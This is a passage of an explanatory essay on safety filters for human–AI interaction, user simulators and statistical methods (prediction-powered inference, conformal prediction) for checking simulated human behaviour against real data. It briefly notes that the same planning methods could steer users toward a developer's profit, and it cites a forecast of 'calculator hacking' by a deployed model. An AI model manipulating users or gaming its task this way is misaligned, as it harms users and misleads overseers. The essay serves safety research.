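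ReGuard's equations also omit the virtual adversary. They maximise over the AI's actions without minimising over the human's, so they treat the driver as part of the environment, like the obstacles. ReGuard learned to advise the simulated drivers used in its training, whereas the original proposal would have required it to handle the worst driver in a predicted set. The test included no real drivers, so it can't show whether people would follow the advice.

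### A filter tested with 83 people

*Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) tested a new safety filter with 83 real people in a racing simulator. They drove on a model of the Silverstone circuit, using a steering wheel and pedals. Everyone drove for five minutes without help, then for a ten-minute test session, then for another five minutes without help. In the test session, 29 people had the new filter, 29 had a conventional one and 25 had no assistance. All of them knew only that they might receive help from an AI.

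The conventional filter leaves the driver alone until the car reaches the edge of the safe set, then takes over completely. The new filter steps in earlier and changes less. It picks the action closest to the driver's own that satisfies

Q(x, u) ≥ 0.7 · V(x),

where V(x) is the value of the car's current state and Q(x, u) is the value if it takes action u. If V is 10, the filter allows any action worth at least 7. If the value drops to 7, the next action must be worth at least 4.9. Each limit is smaller than the last but never reaches zero, so the car should slow its approach to the edge of the safe set and not cross it.

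The new filter brought failures close to zero. Participants who used it left the track significantly less often than those without assistance and were more satisfied with the drive. It changed the driver's input more often than the conventional filter did (30.3% of the time, compared with 19.7%), but its changes were about 40% smaller on average. Drivers with the new filter felt more in control than those with the conventional one, and their sense of control didn't differ significantly from that of unassisted drivers.

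The reduction in collisions with the other car wasn't statistically significant. Oh and colleagues didn't train the filter against an opponent trying to crash, partly because the game didn't let them control the other car. They also say that such training would have made overtaking impossible, since an opponent alongside can always swerve into the car passing it. A predicted action set that included every action the opponent could take would therefore have ruled out racing.

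Some drivers may have come to depend on the filter. After it was switched off, both assisted groups drove slower final laps than they had with help, while the unassisted group kept improving. The differences weren't statistically significant, but they suggest a problem that a simulation would reveal only if it included learning.

This evidence is much stronger than that from the ReGuard advice test, but it concerns an easier problem. The racing filter sits between the driver and the car, so it can correct a bad move after the driver makes it and doesn't need a model of the driver's intentions. A chatbot can't take the metal bowl out of the child's hands, so it has to predict what the child will do with its advice. The racing study did not test that kind of prediction.

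### Several models of the same user

A more recent filter for chatbots does predict how users respond. *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI* (Picano and Niyato, 2026) models how a person becomes too attached to a chatbot in five stages, from using it as a tool to letting it replace human relationships. At each turn, the system estimates the user's stage and chooses among five kinds of reply, from encouraging the companionship to the fallback of directing the user towards other people.

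The system uses three models of how the user's attachment might develop. It allows a reply only if at least one plan starting with that reply keeps the chance of reaching the last stage within eight turns below a set limit in all three models. Suppose the limit is 5%, and the best plan starting with a reply has a 1% chance of reaching the last stage in one model, 3% in another and 6% in the third. The system rejects that reply because the third model's estimate is above the limit.

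Picano and Niyato tested this on 600 simulated conversations of 30 turns each. Harm is the share of conversations that reached the last stage, and helpfulness is an average of scores they assigned to the five kinds of reply:

| How the system chose replies | Harm | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Most helpful reply every time | 99.8% | 1.00 |
| Encouraging or agreeing 70% of the time | 67.7% | 0.76 |
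| Simple filter using only the latest message | 2.7% | 0.67 |
| New system, planning 2 turns | 2.7% | 0.67 |
| New system, planning 7 turns | 0.2% | 0.62 |

Planning two turns ahead was no safer than the simple filter, but planning seven turns ahead nearly eliminated the harm, with some loss of helpfulness. Picano and Niyato report that looking ahead helps more when the fallback is weak. This makes sense because a system with a weak fallback can't rely on fixing a problem later. The two-turn version still sometimes waited too long, leaving no reply that met its limit in 5.1% of turns.

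Using three user models is a compromise between a worst-case set and a single forecast. The models differ from a central estimate by up to 25%, which protects against small errors but not against an error that all three share. For example, Picano and Niyato found no published figure for how often a neutral reply deepens someone's attachment, so they set the basic rate at 6% per turn. If the true rate were 20%, all three models would greatly underestimate it, and a test on simulated users built with the same 6% rate wouldn't reveal the error. Picano and Niyato did check whether language models could detect signs of attachment in 177 real messages, but no real user received the system's replies.

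### The risk of manipulation

A system that can predict how someone will respond to each reply can also choose the reply that makes them do what someone else wants. Bajcsy and Fisac warn that malicious or reckless developers could use their methods this way. A developer would only need to replace the safety margin with the amount a user spends, and the worst-case human with a typical one, for the same planning method to search for the most profitable conversation. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) also warns that simulators that imitate particular emotional states could help criminals automate social engineering (tricking people into giving up money or information).

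A filter that can only give advice has to influence people, even if it is well meant. ReGuard's adviser learned to stress the danger and write its instruction in capital letters for the driver who heeded only urgent advice. Such urgency is reasonable when a car is about to hit something. But the adviser gave advice at 72% of steps in that test, and a real driver who got urgent warnings that often might start ignoring them.

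Bajcsy and Fisac reply that a safety filter needs only a list of things a child might do, which is less useful to a manipulator than a forecast of what a particular child will do. They add that a large set of predicted actions can cover people whose behaviour is unusual in the training data, whom a forecast of typical behaviour would overlook.

The first argument applies to the filter but not to the simulator behind it. A language model that can list possible responses also assigns them probabilities, which anyone who runs the model can use. The second argument depends on the simulator producing unusual people, but simulated populations have mostly been too alike.

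Bajcsy and Fisac also propose securing the filter so that unauthorised people can't remove or alter it. That could stop an outsider from modifying a safe chatbot to harm its users, but a company could still build a manipulative one with no filter. They accept that their approach will need standards and regulatory oversight, and argue that researchers must first establish what a filter can guarantee.

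## How much human data does a simulated result need?

Any guarantee about how people will behave must ultimately be based on observations of people. These are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous to collect, so analysts want to know how few they need.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of using human data in simulation studies. In heuristic validation, researchers adjust the prompt, the settings or the model until the simulation matches human results on one task, then trust it on a related task for which they have no human results. The stadium planners did this when they checked their simulated crowd against a normal graduation and then simulated a severe-weather warning. In statistical calibration, researchers collect human and simulated responses to the same task, measure the difference, and use it to correct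 the simulated result.

Hullman and colleagues accept heuristic validation for exploratory work, such as finding a confusing question before a survey goes out or choosing which of several alarm messages to try on people first. They argue that it can't support a firm conclusion about human behaviour, even when the simulated and human results appear to match. One reason is that a model's errors can differ between the groups an analyst is comparing. If a simulation overstates how many young residents leave a building by 5 percentage points and understates how many older residents leave by 5, the average may be right while the difference between the groups is off by 10. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, but a regression using its labels had a bias of roughly 30%. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of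 the time.

A simulation can also show effects that don't exist in people. Hullman and colleagues describe a replication of 156 psychology and management experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. The models also produced statistically significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. An analyst who looked only at the first figure would overestimate how well the simulation shows which safety measures work.

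### Correcting a simulation with 100 people

Prediction-powered inference is a common method of statistical calibration. In its basic form, the analyst first averages many simulated responses. Then, for a smaller sample of people who each have a simulated counterpart, the analyst subtracts the simulated response from the human one and adds the average difference to the first average.

Suppose a city wants to know how many residents of its tower blocks would leave at once when an alarm rings. An analyst simulates 10,000 residents, and 80% of them leave. The city also holds unannounced drills for 100 residents chosen at random, and the analyst simulates each of those 100 people too:

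| | Twin leaves | Twin stays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real person leaves | 51 | 9 | 60 |
| Real person stays | 27 | 13 | 40 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

In the paired sample, 60% of the real people left and 78% of their twins did, so the twins' figure was 18 percentage points too high. The corrected estimate is therefore 80 − 18 = 62%.

The drills alone would have given 60%. The simulation adds only the other 2 points, because the 100 twins were slightly less likely to leave than the 10,000 simulated residents. This suggests that the drills happened to include slightly too many people who stay put.

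In this example, that adjustment does more harm than good. With the drills alone, the 95% margin of error is 9.6 points either way. With the basic correction it is about 11, because the twins are such poor guides to their counterparts that subtracting their answers adds noise. Later versions of the method therefore give the simulation a weight, λ:

estimate = human average + λ × (average of all simulations − average of the paired simulations).

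A weight of 0 leaves out the simulation, and a weight of 1 gives the basic method. The best weight here is about 0.24, so the estimate is 60 + 0.24 × 2, or about 60.5%. Its margin is 9.4 points, which is 0.2 points narrower than it would be without the ten thousand simulated residents.

The correction works even if the simulator is badly biased, but only under certain conditions. Hullman and colleagues explain that the people in the paired sample must come from the same population as the simulated people, or the analyst must re-weight them to match. If the city had held its drills only in blocks with a friendly caretaker, the correction would apply the caretaker's influence to every other block. The model also must not have learned from the responses of the people in the paired sample.

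### What the correlation is worth

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, work out how much a simulation can help. Let n be the number of people in the paired sample, σ² the variance of their responses, s² the variance of the simulated responses, and ρ the correlation between the two. With an unlimited number of simulations, the variance of the estimate is

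(σ² − 2λρσs + λ²s²) / n.

This is smallest when λ = ρσ/s, which leaves

σ²(1 − ρ²) / n.

The variance from people alone is σ²/n, so the simulation removes at most a share ρ² of it. The same share gives the saving in human data:

| Correlation between person and twin | Fall in variance | People needed to match 1,000 without simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 960 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 750 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 360 |
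| 0.9 | 81% | 190 |

The digital twins in Peng's study had an average correlation of about 0.2 with their human counterparts, which puts them in the first row. For yes-or-no outcomes, Chen and colleagues show that this limit applies, in large samples, to every unbiased way of using the same predictions, so switching to another unbiased formula won't make up for a weak simulator.

Small samples cause a further problem, because the analyst has to estimate the best weight from the same few people. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated when error in that estimate makes the result worse than ignoring the simulation. For data that follow a bell curve, the simulation helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of people sampled. At a correlation of 0.2, the sample needs more than 27 people. A safer version of the method, which estimates the weight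 on one half of the sample and applies it to the other, needs more than 54.

The gains in practice have been about as small as the table suggests. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) simulated answers to American surveys about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court. The uncorrected averages were off by 35% to 86%, depending on the simulation method. After correction with 100 human answers and a tuned weight, they were off by 3% to 5%. Most of that improvement came from the human answers, which would have given an unbiased estimate without any simulation. Adding the simulation was equivalent to having 1% to 7% more respondents on average, and 14% more in the best case. With the weight fixed at 1, adding it was equivalent to discarding a third or more of the human answers.

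Hullman and colleagues report a similar result from a much larger study of moral dilemmas. Adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones gave an effective sample size of at most 11,275 human decisions. They ask whether researchers who have collected enough human data to measure a simulator's bias would be just as satisfied with the human data alone. At these correlations they often would be, unless each human response is very expensive.

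A developer with a few hundred human responses could also use them to train a better simulator. Krsteski and colleagues found that, with a fixed number of responses, keeping most of them for the correction worked better. A trained model may still be wrong, and a developer who has used every response for training has none left to measure the error.

### How many people is a model worth?

Sometimes an analyst has human answers to similar questions but none to the question at hand. In *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) use those human answers to decide how many simulated answers to include.

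Counting too many simulated answers gives false precision. In one illustration, 40% of people would say yes to a question, but 60% of the model's answers are yes. With a handful of simulated answers, the confidence interval is wide enough to include 40%. By about 18 answers, it has narrowed around the wrong value.

Huang and colleagues therefore simulate answers to old questions and find the largest number of simulated answers for which the intervals still contain the human average about as often as they should. From this they estimate how many human respondents the model is worth. GPT-4o was worth about 58 on questions about American public opinion, the highest of the eight models tested. On school mathematics questions, every model was worth about 20 or fewer. A poll of 58 people has a margin of error of up to 13 percentage points, and a poll of 20 has a margin of up to 22. These models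 are no longer current, but the method would work with newer ones.

*How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) defines a related measure, the amount of human data a conventional statistical model would need to predict as well as the language model does. If data from 50 people would be enough, a developer might prefer to recruit 50 people instead of using the language model.

Huang and colleagues' method assumes that the new question resembles the old ones. With enough past surveys on fire safety, an emergency planner could apply it to a new question about fire doors, but not to one about the city's first chemical leak.

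### Sizing a set of predicted actions

A safety filter needs a set of possible human actions rather than an average. Conformal prediction uses human data to choose the size of that set so that it contains the person's actual action as often as the designer specifies.

Suppose a car predicts where each pedestrian will walk, and its designers want a zone around the predicted path that contains the real path 90% of the time. For each of 99 recorded pedestrians, they measure the greatest distance between the predicted path and the real one. They use the 90th smallest of these distances as the radius of the zone. If a new pedestrian is no different from the recorded ones, that person's distance is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being within the radius.

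In general, with N recorded cases and an allowed miss rate α, the radius is the k-th smallest distance, where

k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

The zone contains the path at the chosen rate even when the prediction is poor. Larger prediction errors make the zone wider and the car slower.

The formula also sets a minimum amount of human data. Since k can't be larger than N, a miss rate of 1 in 100 requires at least 99 recorded people, 1 in 1,000 requires 999, and 1 in a million requires 999,999. With fewer people, the zone must be infinitely wide to keep the guarantee.

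The same method works for a list of actions. A language model could rank what a child might do with a chatbot's advice, from most to least likely. The designers would then watch 99 children and note where each child's actual choice fell in the ranking. If 90 picked one of the top three actions, a set of those three would meet the 90% target. But if using the metal bowl is fourth on the list and 2% of children do it, the set leaves it out and still meets the target. A filter meant to prevent the fire needs a much lower miss rate, which requires observing many more children.

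The guarantee is also an average over all pedestrians. If a tenth of them are children, the zone could reach 90% overall while containing 95% of adults' paths but only 45% of children's.

### When the car changes the pedestrian

Conformal prediction assumes that nobody could tell from the data which cases were recorded first and which are new. A new safety system can break that assumption just by being used. The designers measure how pedestrians behave around the current car, choose a radius and program the car to respect it. The car now drives differently, so pedestrians respond differently, and the radius may no longer fit. Binny (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, calls this an endogenous distribution shift because the system itself causes the change.

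*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) simulates a pedestrian who moves away from a nearby car, but the car's predictions ignore that reaction. When the researchers set the radius once and didn't correct it for the pedestrian's reaction to the car's new driving, the share of paths inside the zone fell from the intended 90% to nearly zero. Measuring the radius again after each change to the car's driving also wasn't enough, at least at first, because each new radius was based on the pedestrian's reaction to the car's previous driving.

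Their solution starts with a radius wide enough to be safe whatever the car does. The car drives that way for 1,000 runs, and the designers measure the radius q that would have been enough. They then plan a slightly bolder way of driving and set

new radius = q + β × (size of the change in driving),

where β is a limit on how strongly the pedestrian can react to a change in the car. Repeating this shrank the radius until it settled at about 0.78, compared with 0.54 for the methods that failed, and kept the zone at its 90% target throughout.

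How much the shift matters depends on how strongly others react. In a second simulation, with drones that had all learned to avoid each other, even the uncorrected methods caused no collisions. But the designers have to know β, and that requires evidence about people. Such a limit is plausible for walking, where a small change in a car's speed usually produces a small change in someone's path, but much less plausible for a chatbot, where adding the word "microwave-safe" can change which bowl a child takes from the cupboard. The pedestrians in this study also followed a simple formula, so the results prove nothing about real pedestrians.

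### 252 ways to run the same study

Human data can also mislead if analysts choose their simulator after seeing the results. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) simulated 85 people who had answered two psychology questionnaires, one on whether the world is just and one on feelings towards racial groups. Cummins simulated them in 252 ways, varying the model, its temperature or reasoning effort, the personal details in the prompt, and whether the questions came all at once or separately. A researcher could defend each of these choices.

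The two questionnaires had a correlation of 0.26 in the human data. In the simulations, it ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. Changing even one setting could change the conclusion. With GPT-3.5 and all other settings held constant, the correlation was 0.17 at a temperature of 0, zero at 0.5, 0.24 at 1 and −0.18 at 1.5. Cummins also repeated part of a well-known study of simulated voters, using 66 combinations of settings. Agreement with the human data was 0.72 in the original study and ranged from 0.23 to 0.84 across the 53 combinations that produced usable results.

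The choice of model alone can greatly affect how closely simulated answers match real ones. Wang and colleagues asked eleven models about party preference without describing anyone in particular. Depending on the model, 27% to 72% of the answers would have had to change to match the real distribution.

Developers have a reason to choose the settings that make their agents look best. A company that tried all 31 simulators in the customer-service study and reported only the most favourable result would overstate its agent's success rate by 14 percentage points, even though it accurately described a real test.

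Cummins recommends that researchers write down in advance what the simulation is for, which human data they will compare it with, and how they will measure success. They should report results for all reasonable settings. If they want to pick the best settings, they should use half of the human data to choose them and the other half to check the choice.

That check is only useful with enough people. When Cummins tried it on the 85 participants, the best settings gave a correlation of 0.169 in the first half, almost exactly the human figure of 0.165. In the second half they gave −0.02, while the human figure was 0.357. The human correlations in the two halves differed by almost 0.2, so much of the apparent success and failure was chance. Measuring a correlation like this to within 0.1 would take more than 300 people. In the voter study, which had 500 people, the best settings did nearly as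 well in the second half as in the first.

Statistical calibration reduces this problem as well. If the analyst fixes the settings before looking at the paired sample, a bad choice makes the corrected estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

### When nobody can run the trial

All of these methods need people doing the task, and a safety analyst often can't get them because the new alarm doesn't exist yet, the accident is rare, or the trial might hurt someone.

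The simulation overstated departures by 18 points compared with the city's drills using the old bell. An analyst could subtract 18 points from the simulated result for a new spoken warning, but this is heuristic validation again, because the analyst would be assuming that the simulator's error is the same for both alarms. If the simulator overstates the response to speech by 30 points, the corrected figure will still be 12 points too high.

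When a behaviour is rare, even an excellent simulator barely reduces the amount of human data needed. Suppose 1 resident in 1,000 would go back into a burning building. A simulator identifies 90% of these people and wrongly picks out 1% of everyone else, so it is right about 99% of residents. But because so few residents would go back, about eleven in every twelve people it picks out would not. By Chen and colleagues' formula, the squared correlation is only 0.07. Estimating the rate to within half its value either way would take about 15,400 real people without the simulator and 14,200 with it, which is still far too many to expose to a fire in an experiment.

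Analysts can sometimes collect human data on what people do before the harm occurs. A researcher could have children follow a chatbot's recipe in a kitchen where the microwave doesn't work, and count how many put a metal bowl in it. The physics of metal in a working microwave is known, so the trial can measure the uncertain part, the children's behaviour, without starting a fire. This works less well when signs of danger, such as smoke, would change what people do.

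Near-miss records show how people react to real danger. If a fleet of cars has 100 near misses for every crash, engineers can check a simulator against 100 times as many events. They also need to know how often a near miss becomes a crash. A simulator that matched the near misses but turned 1 in 50 of them into crashes, when the true figure was 1 in 100, would double the predicted number of crashes. The records may also leave out the worst drivers. A recorder that saves data only when someone brakes hard will miss a distracted driver who never brakes and avoids a crash by luck. And the records describe reactions to existing cars, so they are weak evidence of how people would react to a new one that drives differently.

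Driving simulators allow researchers to test the new system and collect enough cases of a rare event. Every participant can meet a child running into the road, although those who have met one will be watching for the next. The 83 people who tried the racing filter in a simulator gave direct evidence of how drivers respond to it, with no risk of a real crash. But correcting a generative model with such data makes it match people in driving simulators, who know they can't be hurt. Researchers could estimate how far this behaviour differs from real driving by comparing ordinary manoeuvres in the simulator and on the road. If people brake later in the simulator in routine traffic, researchers should allow for at least that much difference in its results for emergencies.

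Staged release is the only one of these remedies in which the developer observes real people using the real system. The developer starts with a few users or tight limits and expands only if the results match the forecast. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' method is a mathematical version of this that starts with a wide margin and takes new measurements before each change. The early users need to resemble the later ones, because a trial with enthusiastic volunteers may reveal little about people who never wanted the product.

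Small stages also can't rule out rare harm. If 3,000 people each use a chatbot once without harm, the risk could still be 1 in 1,000, as with 3,000 safe simulations. At that rate, a release to a million people would harm about 1,000 of them. The first stage is a trial on people, so the developer needs good evidence of safety before it begins. For the most serious harms, that evidence will have to come from something other than the staged release.

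Staged release is much better at catching a forecast that is badly wrong about something fairly common. OpenAI forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but a first stage of 100,000 replies would probably have produced about 35. If the forecast had been right, the chance of seeing six or more would have been less than 1%. A developer could decide before the release begins to stop expanding it at six cases, so that nobody has to choose a limit after seeing the result.
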